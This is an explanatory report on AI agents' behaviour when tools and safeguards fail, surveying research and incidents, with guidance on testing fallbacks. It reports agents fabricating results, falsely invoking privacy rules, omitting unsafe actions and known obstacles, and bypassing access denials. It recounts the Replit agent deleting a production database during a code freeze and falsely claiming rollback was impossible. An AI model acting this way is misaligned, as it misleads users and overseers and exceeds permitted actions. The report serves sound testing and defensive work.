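In another test, the researchers changed only what the faulty tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable.

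The agent that reported $32,000 had added up real rows without noticing that others were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call all these false answers fabrication, including this one, although the agent had not invented anything. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call no more than once. After a permission error, by contrast, the conversation contained a clear message that the read had failed, so an unsupported figure looks more like a guess.

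As expected from this distinction, when the researchers told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, false answers fell from 15% to 6% after permission errors but went from 38% to 40% with partial data.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor. A stronger model supervised the agent after an error appeared, and code checked the main figures in the final answer against the tools' results and recalculated simple totals. If a check failed, the agent had one chance to revise its answer. The monitor reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Supervision alone added an average of 6.4 model calls to a run of about 11 steps.

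The code checks were important because an early version of the monitor, which asked a model whether each answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. But code can't detect missing data by checking only the data the agent received. With partial data, the monitor reduced false answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and in 224 of 324 such runs it never acted because no error had appeared. Recalculating the revenue total from the rows the agent received would have given $32,000 again. The monitor needed outside information, such as the number of rows in the original file.

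Simple booking assistants can also invent results instead of reporting a failed lookup. In *When the Database Fails*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) tested six small open models with a database that returned an error, an empty result or the wrong kind of result, such as restaurants for a hotel search. On one set of dialogues, the models invented results in 39.7% of cases after an error, 34.3% after an empty result and 47.8% after the wrong kind of result. The average of these rates is about 41%, but the paper's overall figure is 30.5%, which appears to include successful lookups, where the rate was zero.

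Step-by-step instructions for each type of failure cut the average rate of invented results to about 20%. They helped most after explicit errors, where the rate fell to 14.2%, compared with 26.3% after empty results. The software identified invented results by matching text patterns, which may have overcounted them. When people rated a small sample of replies, they found false claims in only 4 of the 21 from models without special instructions.

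### "No records found" and false appeals to safety

In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models routine requests, such as looking up an order history or a medical record. The models' tools signaled success but returned an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or one record with its contents missing. Of the 396 runs that finished normally, Singh classed 56.6% as fabrication and 43.2% as an honest report of a technical failure. In the remaining run, the model said that the task exceeded the limits of its functions, which Singh classed as a false appeal to safety.

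The 56.6% figure overstates how often the models invented something, because Singh counts replies such as "no transactions found" as fabrication. Even a working database returns an empty list when no record matches, so that reply can be a correct reading of the result. Replies in different categories can also differ only slightly. A reply that no profile data was available for a user counted as fabrication, while a reply that the model had been unable to retrieve the profile counted as honest.

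An unfamiliar error code gives no evidence about whether any records exist. If an agent reads it as an empty allergy history, a doctor might prescribe a drug that harms the patient. Tools can prevent this confusion by returning different values for "searched and found nothing" and "could not search". Safeguards should likewise distinguish a passed check from an unfinished one.

Singh then added a sentence to the models' instructions telling them to prioritize privacy and not share restricted information. The number of runs in which a model falsely cited safety or policy rose from 1 of 396 (0.25%) to 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records. In one, a model said that it couldn't access a patient's allergy history "due to privacy and security protocols", but the tool had failed and no rule prohibited the lookup. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is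 uncertain because the lower rate is based on a single case.

These replies present a fault as a denial of permission. The user may ask for permission they already have, while the operator sees what looks like a working safeguard and leaves the database broken. The final replies don't show whether a model noticed the empty result and made up an excuse, or sincerely applied the privacy instruction too broadly.

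Operators could search their logs for replies that mention privacy or policy after a tool returned nothing. In the runs without the privacy instruction, this search raised no false alarms. But it missed the one case Singh had counted, because the model's reply contained none of the search terms.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Agents can also fail to report their own unsafe behavior. In the error-injection experiments by Jha and colleagues, agents disclosed 51% of their medium- and high-severity unsafe behaviors. Some of the omissions were plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the unsafe actions they had completed.

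With GPT-5, disclosure ranged from about 54% in Magentic-One to 86% in Codex. Codex also produced most of GPT-5's false or unsupported claims, including 80 in the task with a missing web page, so an agent that discloses its actions can still be wrong about the result. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed 68% of its unsafe behaviors in the small pilot. In one run, it mentioned a workaround in its final answer but did not mention that it had saved instructions for repeating it.

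Some of these omissions may be due to length limits set by the user. Several prompts asked for a one-line answer or a summary of no more than two sentences, which left little room to describe a long search. A length limit is a poor reason to leave out an exposed password, but it may explain why an agent didn't list every folder it had opened.

The agents' records contained these actions, so omitting them differs from failing to notice missing data. But the study doesn't show whether an agent deliberately withheld an action or just didn't consider it worth mentioning.

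Newer models still do not always report obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions.

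Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's description of the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles". The word "known" suggests that the models noticed the obstacles but didn't report them, which would help explain why instructions worked. The honesty instruction that Kaynar and colleagues tested also worked best when the agent had received an explicit error. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If models report obstacles more carefully in tests, omissions could be more common in everyday use.

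### The Replit database

Jha and colleagues also cite a well-known case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's production database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that it should not change anything. Lemkin described the incident publicly and posted screenshots of the agent's messages. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

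The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently. Lemkin also said that the agent had produced fake data and false test results during the project.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is much weaker evidence. It wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. But a model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what caused the action. Investigators could check the database logs to confirm whether a query had returned nothing, but not whether the agent had panicked.

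The published messages also don't show whether the agent was guessing when it said a rollback would fail or was contradicting something it had read. Its tool log might show whether it checked the rollback feature before answering.

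## Stopping, asking a person and other safe fallbacks

When the scanner fails in the upload example, the agent can safely stop and ask the user, because it hasn't sent anything yet and a delay does little damage. Stopping is riskier when the agent is partway through a change or when waiting causes harm. Reducing an agent's permissions, asking for approval and handing over to a person are also safe only under certain conditions, and the fault that triggers the fallback can undermine those conditions.

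### Quitting a risky task

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become safer when told they can quit. They ran 12 models, counting one model's two modes separately, on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are innocent but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

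Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it had a safe way to continue or to find out more. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

The option to quit raised safety by only 0.17 points on average, while the detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows five of the models.

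| Model | Safety, quitting not mentioned | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Runs in which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell by 0.03 on average, but it fell more in models that followed the instruction. Among the six commercial models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10, while safety rose by 0.64. Five of the six open models quit in fewer than 9% of runs, so quitting could lower their helpfulness only slightly.

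These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Every scenario was risky by design, so the study doesn't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a safe task.

A newer test, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measures both kinds of mistake using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail or a failed tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and declines or asks for clarification on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping. The test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7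 but predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### Stopping halfway

Some agents in that test recognized the problem but stopped too late, which Liu and colleagues call "post-hoc abstention". For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, find no window seat, and then report that it could not rebook. The user would then have no flight and be worse off than if the agent had never started.

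Stopping is safe only if the state the agent leaves behind is acceptable to the user. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 600. Any program that reads only one of the two databases will miss some customers. A limit on steps or retries can cause the same problem, because it ends the run regardless of what is unfinished.

Database programmers avoid partly finished changes by using transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all. An agent's task often spans several services that don't share a transaction, but the agent can still reduce the risk by finishing its checks before the first change, reserving a new seat before giving up the old one, and deleting original files only after confirming the copies. The host can also record each unfinished change so that someone can complete or undo it.

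### A pull-over after a misread collision

Driverless cars also have fallbacks meant to be safe, and official investigations have examined failures of these fallbacks. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped.

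After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on the type of collision. In one case, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled the car over with a pedestrian underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from outside reports that Cruise commissioned. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

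Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a maneuver a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car left in traffic may cause another collision. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian. The outside engineers found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense; the car carried out the fallback planned for a different kind of accident.

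Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the updated software would have kept the car still. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision, even though this may block traffic. Cruise had already faced criticism for cars stranded in the street, which may have encouraged it to favor moving. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

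A rollback can cause damage when a software agent has misdiagnosed the problem. If a monitoring tool breaks just after an update, the agent may conclude that the update failed and restore yesterday's database, erasing today's orders. Before taking any recovery step that changes something, the agent should confirm its diagnosis with evidence that doesn't come from the broken component.

### Reducing permissions

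A cruder fallback limited the harm in the Cruise crash. The trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, and the software slowed the car to a stop in response, without detecting the cause of the slip. Without that response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

A host can restrict an agent before anyone knows what went wrong, for example by allowing it only to read files while the scanner is down. This is safe if the remaining tools can't cause the harm the scanner was meant to prevent and the agent doesn't need the removed tools to clean up. A read-only agent with no way to send data out can't leak the report, but it also can't delete the decrypted copy it made of a customer file or repair a half-finished migration. The host should complete that cleanup itself or give the agent permission to do only that.

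Restrictions also don't ensure that the agent finishes the task. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that blocking unsafe steps rarely led agents to finish safely, and that they recovered from a block in at most 21% of cases. The tests of coding agents under strict policies showed that an agent may also spend a lot of time and money on workarounds. If the task is impossible under the reduced permissions, the host should end it and tell the user.

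### Asking before a change

Asking a person to approve every step would be exhausting, so it helps to know which steps matter most. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs with correct ones on τ-bench, a test of simulated airline and retail customer service. Each extra or missing action that changed something, such as a cancellation, cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the type of service. Each extra or missing read-only step cut the odds by 1% to 19%. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a needless cancellation leaves the customer with the wrong booking. Only 14% to 18% of steps changed anything, so checks could be limited to those steps.

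SABER describes each proposed change in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules just beforehand and trims the older conversation. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a version of the test in which Cuadron and colleagues had corrected errors.

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without SABER | Retail, with SABER |
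|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The gains were large for the weakest model and small or absent for the others. Confirmation and reminders contributed about equally. In a separate test with Qwen on the airline tasks, each alone raised the score by about 10 percentage points, and both together raised it by about 20. On the retail tasks, each worked slightly better alone than with the other.

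Approval protects the user if the person understands the change and has the authority to allow it, and if the host then runs exactly what the person approved. A language model played the user in these tests, so they did not include an absent or bored user. A real person who sees many harmless requests may start approving them by habit, much as the Therac-25 operators learned to press "P". SABER also runs the agent's next action directly after the user responds. This prevents endless confirmations, but a revised action might run without the user seeing it.

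Frequent confirmation requests can also take up a lot of staff time. If an agent makes one change every six steps and asks a person to confirm each one, a 30-step task needs five confirmations. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would need 5,000 confirmations, which would take staff about 42 hours a day at 30 seconds each. The company could reduce this time by requiring confirmation only for changes that are severe or hard to reverse.

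### Waymo's requests in the San Francisco power cut

Handing over to a person works if someone competent is available before the harm occurs. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed. It then waits until they answer.

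Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so their normal method for handling them mostly worked.

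Waymo's telephone line for emergency services backed up as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) recorded 31 calls to the line from the city's 911 dispatchers, who spent most of their call time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it could not fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Canceling new rides did not immediately clear the cars already on the road.

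Each request for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, but Waymo had introduced the rule early in its deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help one at a time, but in a power cut hundreds can need it at once. Outsiders can't easily judge the spare capacity. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the senator reports that none of seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

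Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the load on staff but relies more on the cars' decisions. The cars' performance at the 7,000 dark signals is some evidence that those decisions are sound, though remote staff helped at an unknown share of the signals.

### When requests outpace reviewers

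Human reviewers of software agents have the same limit. Suppose that a team can handle 40 approval requests an hour and normally receives 30. A shared scanner then fails, and the agents send 60 an hour. The backlog grows by

60 − 40 = 20 requests an hour

After three hours, 60 requests are waiting. The team handles 40 an hour, so a new request will wait 1.5 hours. If demand then returns to 30 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes another six hours to clear, so the three-hour fault causes nine hours of delays.

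Average demand is a poor guide to how many agents will ask for help at once, because the requests share a cause. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 3% chance of asking in a given hour, fewer than one hour in 1,000 would bring more than 50 requests. But one failed scanner could make all 1,000 agents ask at the same time.

A host can combine requests with the same cause so that a person makes, for example, one decision about a scanner instead of hundreds about separate uploads. It can also stop starting new tasks when the queue gets too long. If a request for a severe action expires unanswered, the host should block the action. It should also recheck any approval that arrives after a long wait.

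Agents may also ask for more help just when people have less time to give it. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* followed two models through 120 simulated healthcare runs in which technical, human and staffing problems accumulated. The number of plans that left the core of the task to a person rose from 0 to 54 to 88 over successive stages. By the last stage, every plan asked for some human support, and 102 of the 120 marked the request as urgent, so staff could hardly use that label to decide what to handle first.

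An agent can also hand over too late. Some engineers want agents to respond first to computer outages and call a person only when they get stuck. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that in some complex outage the agents will instead attempt repairs that make things worse. The people who then take over will have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, possibly while the agents keep making more. This is a forecast, but a late handover has already happened at Cruise, where remote staff connected only after the car had started its maneuver. The host should first stop the agent's actions, then give the person a record of what it changed and what it left unfinished.

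## How to test failure paths

Evidence from ordinary software strongly supports testing failure paths. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used data storage and processing systems. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, usually meaning that all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of the 48, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal, then handled it wrongly. Wrong error handling played a part in only 25% of the less severe failures.

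Simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In a quarter of them, the code ignored the error or only logged it. In others, the code shut down a whole cluster over a minor error. Some error handlers were unfinished and contained little more than a programmer's note to complete them later, and one of these took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Another 23% came from code so wrong that running it once would have exposed the bug.

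These systems had already been tested extensively, including with random error injection, so Yuan and colleagues recommend working backward: find each piece of error-handling code, then write a test that reaches it. An agent's developer can do this for the fallbacks coded into the host. An improvised fallback has no code to start from, so the developer has to start from the safeguard it might skip.

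About a third of the catastrophic failures were more complicated. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported almost every block of data it read as corrupt. The storage system accepted the reports and marked intact data as unrecoverable. Its programmers had planned for corrupt data but not for false reports of it.

### Chaos engineering

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that Netflix ran in its live service to shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers could respond quickly. Netflix engineers came to routinely design their services to survive such losses. Chaos engineering is the broader practice of experimenting on a running system to build confidence that it can withstand failures.

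Engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix was the number of videos users started per second. They then cause a fault for a small group of users and compare that group with one that has no fault. For example, if the fault is in the service that stores where each viewer stopped watching, videos should start from the beginning, and viewers should start about as many as before. Netflix automated these experiments because its system changed constantly and old results became less reliable. Test results for an agent also go out of date when the developer changes the model, the instructions or a tool.

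Netflix's measure shows whether the service still works. The closest equivalent for an agent is the share of tasks it finishes, but that measure counts a task as finished even if the agent uploaded the report unscanned. A chaos experiment on an agent therefore also needs to measure whether protections such as the scan stayed in place.

Small experiments can also miss failures that appear only at full scale. Basiri and colleagues describe a fallback in which a program queries the service behind a cache directly when the cache fails, and they consider the extra load acceptable for a short time. Amazon used the same fallback to look up shipping speeds, and its website went down when all the caches failed at once. An experiment that disabled the cache for a few users would probably have passed, because the database behind it could have handled their queries.

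Engineers disagree about whether to run such experiments on live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, cites some who consider live testing its main purpose, because test environments behave differently, and others who prefer an isolated copy. For an agent's safeguards, the copy seems clearly better. Disabling the scanner in a live system could leak a real report, whereas a test on a copy can use an invented report and a destination the developer controls.

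### Why ordinary tests miss these paths

Most agent benchmarks assume that tools work, as Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bench2Robust*. A test that uses real services may meet an occasional fault, but not often enough. Suppose that a scanner timeout occurs in 0.5% of runs. The chance that 200 runs include no timeout at all is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Even if a timeout occurs during testing, the agent may handle it correctly that time. If a scan times out in 0.5% of runs and the agent skips it after one in ten of those timeouts, the agent skips the scan in 0.05% of runs. A 200-run test then has only a 9.5% chance of showing the failure.

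With fault injection, the developer can cause the timeout in all 200 runs. If no harm appears, the harm rate after a timeout could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which 200 harmless runs would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.5%

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so the developer would need about 3,000 harmless runs to bring it down to 0.1%.

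The 1.5% applies only to runs with a timeout. Since timeouts occur in 0.5% of runs, they would cause harm in at most 0.0075% of all runs, or about one in 13,000. Without injection, 200 harmless runs would limit the overall rate only to 1.5%. But a company that uploads 10,000 reports a day could still leak unscanned reports on most days at the lower rate, since

10,000 × 0.000075 = 0.75 a day

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one easy task 200 times provides little evidence about other tasks.

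The fault also has to reach the agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), 55 of the 450 runs meant to include faults had none, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a set of 356 safety tasks, agents failed 35% to 49% of tasks before reaching the risky step, for example because they couldn't download a file. If 80 of the 200 upload runs end before the agent tries to scan the report, only 120 count, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to 2.5%.

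### A test design

A developer can build a test of failure paths in seven steps.

1. List the safeguards and what each one depends on. The upload needs a scan and an authorization. If both services use the same login system, a single fault there could disable both.

2. Fail each safeguard on its own, then each shared dependency. Random faults mostly hit other tools, which is why Ma and colleagues also aimed faults at the protective service.

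3. Vary the type, timing and persistence of the fault. The scanner might time out, return an error, or return a normal-looking result that covers only part of the file. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), a test that uses the code-hosting platform GitLab, places some faults before a change takes effect and others after it. In one condition, the agent loses its permission partway through, after it has already saved a change.

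4. Pair every run with an error-free run of the same task. The difference between them shows what the fault added. Iannillo and colleagues also ran each task with the injection software connected but inactive, which confirmed that the software itself did not disturb the agents.

5. Include both faults and denials. An agent that always persists will mishandle the denials, and one that always stops will abandon tasks it could have finished.

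6. Read the outcome from actual effects, such as the files at the destination, and not from the agent's final reply.

7. Score completion, protection and honest reporting separately. *AgentFaultBench* has a strict measure that requires the correct final state, the required procedure, a properly formatted reply and no false claim of completion. This is a high standard, but an agent that breaks a rule and one that makes a formatting mistake both fail it. Separate scores distinguish them.

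The developer should also decide in advance whether each fault will clear. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, temporary faults had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so an agent that retries once will succeed in half of those runs and fail in the rest, despite behaving identically. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues instead make the right response clear by assigning each training run one of three situations: the original tool can still work, only a substitute can work, or nothing can.

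Applied to the report upload, the design gives a plan like this.

| What the test does | Right outcome | What the final reply should include |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything working | Uploaded after a clean scan | The upload succeeded |
| Makes the scanner time out once | Uploaded after a second attempt at the scan | The upload succeeded |
| Keeps the scanner down but provides an equivalent one | Uploaded after a scan by the substitute | The agent used another scanner |
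| Keeps the scanner down with no substitute | Not uploaded | The scan failed and nothing was uploaded |
| Makes the scanner return "clean" after one page | Not uploaded until a full scan passes | The first scan was incomplete |
| Has the authorization service deny the upload | Not uploaded by any route | The upload was denied |
| Makes the upload time out after the file arrives | One copy at the destination | Whether the agent confirmed that the file arrived |

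The same protection rule applies to every row. For each copy that reaches any outside destination, the test checks that the exact version sent had a full, clean scan and a valid authorization when it left. This would also catch an agent that emailed the report or pasted it into a web form, even if nobody had thought to list those routes.

Suppose the agent uploads an unscanned report in 12 of 200 runs with the scanner down, and in 4 of 200 runs with everything working. The fault then accounts for about 4 percentage points of the 6% rate of unscanned uploads. The other 2 points need a different fix, because the agent sometimes skips the scan even when the scanner works.

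Running each of the seven rows 200 times takes 1,400 runs. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha and colleagues paid an average of about $0.45 per run with GPT-5, so the full set would cost about $630 at that price. Their tasks were short, and longer ones would cost more.

### What published tools inject and score

Several research groups have built tools that a developer could adapt. One, which Jha and colleagues call noisy containers, intercepts an agent's web traffic and operating system requests and returns an error such as "page not found" with a probability that the tester sets. It works with different hosts without changes to them. It mainly scores unsafe behavior, so it suits these tests better than tools that score only completed tasks.

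Checks on the final result can also wrongly fail an agent that takes an unusual but permitted route. Davidovich and colleagues found this in Boundary-Bench, which enforces security restrictions on coding agents and measures success and cost. They reviewed failed runs in which the agent had met the stated goal, and corrected the checks for five tasks. On one task, the original check failed all 36 attempts under the strictest policy, but the corrected check passed 81% of them. Tests of failure paths are especially likely to have this problem because their designers usually write the checks with the normal path in mind.

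*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of four types of fault. A fault is either an obvious error or a plausible wrong value, and it is either temporary or permanent. Each task has a graph of steps that gives every valid solution, so the test can distinguish an agent that finds another route from one that tries tools at random. It also counts wasted calls.

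Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 77% of ToolMaze tasks when there were no faults, 49% with a temporary error and 27% with a permanent one, but about 6% when a tool returned a wrong value. When its instructions warned of failures and described how to recover, it finished 76% with a temporary error and 28% with a temporary wrong value. A developer who tests only with obvious errors would greatly overestimate how well such an agent copes with faults.

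WAREX adds failures to existing tests of web agents by passing their traffic through a proxy, a program that can delay or replace web pages. In *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025), network errors reduced success on one set of tasks from 12.4% to 3.7%. Telling the agent to refresh the page raised it to 7.1%, but the same advice didn't help on another set. These agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the method still works with newer ones. The average cost per task also fell by 71% on the first set because many agents gave up early, so a low cost under faults doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is efficient.

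Most of these tools use faults that their designers selected. For MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues instead based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes in public tool servers. About 71% of the injected faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed results, and 10% are delays or missing replies. The mix may differ from what agents encounter, because 91% of the faults are permanent and users are more likely to report a tool that stays broken than a timeout that clears in a minute.

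| Tool | What it injects | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy containers | File, permission and web errors | Unsafe behavior, and whether the agent reported it |
| Boundary-Bench | Security restrictions enforced by the operating system | Task success and cost |
| ToolMaze | Explicit errors and wrong values, temporary or permanent | Task success, recovery and wasted calls |
| Bench2Robust | Nine types of tool failure, and blocked tools | Task success |
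| WAREX | Slow, broken or missing web pages | Task success, time and cost |
| MCP-Injector | Errors, wrong results and delays, in the proportions that users report | Answer quality, completed runs and time |

Apart from noisy containers, these tools mainly measure whether the agent still finishes its task. None of the main scores would count an unscanned upload as a problem unless the developer added a check for it. A developer can, however, reuse the tools' fault injection with a different score.

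Larger models did not reliably recover better. Among six open models on ToolMaze, each tenfold increase in size went with about 18 more percentage points of ordinary task success but only 5 more points of recovery. With MCP-Injector, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. Developers can't assume that a model that does better on ordinary tasks will also handle faults better.

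### When a workaround earns full marks

The same access error can result from a fault or a denial, so a test that rewards every workaround also rewards agents for bypassing denials. Suppose a test has 100 runs, each with an access error. In 50 runs, a login has expired and the agent may renew it. In the other 50, the owner has denied access. An agent that gets past every error scores 100% for completion, while one that renews the expired logins and stops at the denials scores 50%. If the test scored correct responses instead, the first agent would get 50% and the second 100%. A developer who chose between them by completion would therefore choose the agent that bypasses denials.

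Bench2Robust counts authentication errors, along with timeouts and server errors, among the failures that an agent should recover from. This makes sense in the simulation, where these errors occur at random and no tool has more than two random failures in a row, so the agent can try again. In real use, however, an authentication error may mean that the agent isn't allowed access.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small model with these faults. Training raised the success rate for authentication errors by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 to 7.3 points for the other errors with an explicit message (timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses). The model may only have learned a harmless retry, but the score doesn't measure whether it also became more likely to push past a real denial. The result comes from a single training run.

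The researchers included training runs in which every useful tool was blocked and the agent should have stopped. They left these runs out of their main results because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. They also gave no training reward for stopping, so that the model wouldn't learn to quit too early. That concern is reasonable, but these choices mean the published scores measure persistence much better than they measure whether the agent stops when it should.

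ToolMaze handles this better, because it counts a sensible stop as recovery when a tool has failed permanently and no alternative exists. Kaynar and colleagues treat a permission error as a fault that an agent can respond to by switching tools, but they record an agent that stops and honestly reports failure separately from one that gives a false answer.

A test designer can decide on the right response to each error before running any agent. Woo and colleagues did this for errors that call for a retry, a correction or a stop. The right response to an ambiguous error, such as a missing file, depends on context that the test has to supply. *AgentFaultBench* distinguishes between a permission denial, a rate limit and a temporary overload, and notes that stopping at the denial may be right even though the task fails.

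Giving an agent full marks every time it stops would also be a mistake. However, runs without errors, and runs where the agent is allowed to use a substitute for what failed, would reveal an agent that never acts.

### Errors by model judges

The files at the destination show whether the agent sent a report, but not whether it tried and failed or whether its final reply was honest. Researchers often have another language model judge both from the record of the run.

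A good test needs both a model that judges the run and programs that check the final state of files and websites, because each misses unsafe behavior that the other catches. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the two methods, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model being tested, the judge labeled the run safe although the programs had detected real harm, such as a leaked document. Many of these cases involved security or credentials. But the programs missed unsafe attempts that had no lasting effect. Among the runs by o3-mini that reached the risky step, the judge found unsafe behavior in 73% and the programs in 32%.

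Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used fault injection to test the judges. Ghafouri introduced eight kinds of error into correct records of an agent's work with patient data, producing 416 faulty records, and had six open models judge the records. When the judges saw only the final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check, and a grader like that would also accept a report uploaded without a scan.

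Judges did much better with access to the clinical evidence. Together with a program that could read the full patient record, they detected 97% of the introduced errors. Also showing them the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at detecting misreported values. An agent's explanation may make a wrong figure seem more plausible.

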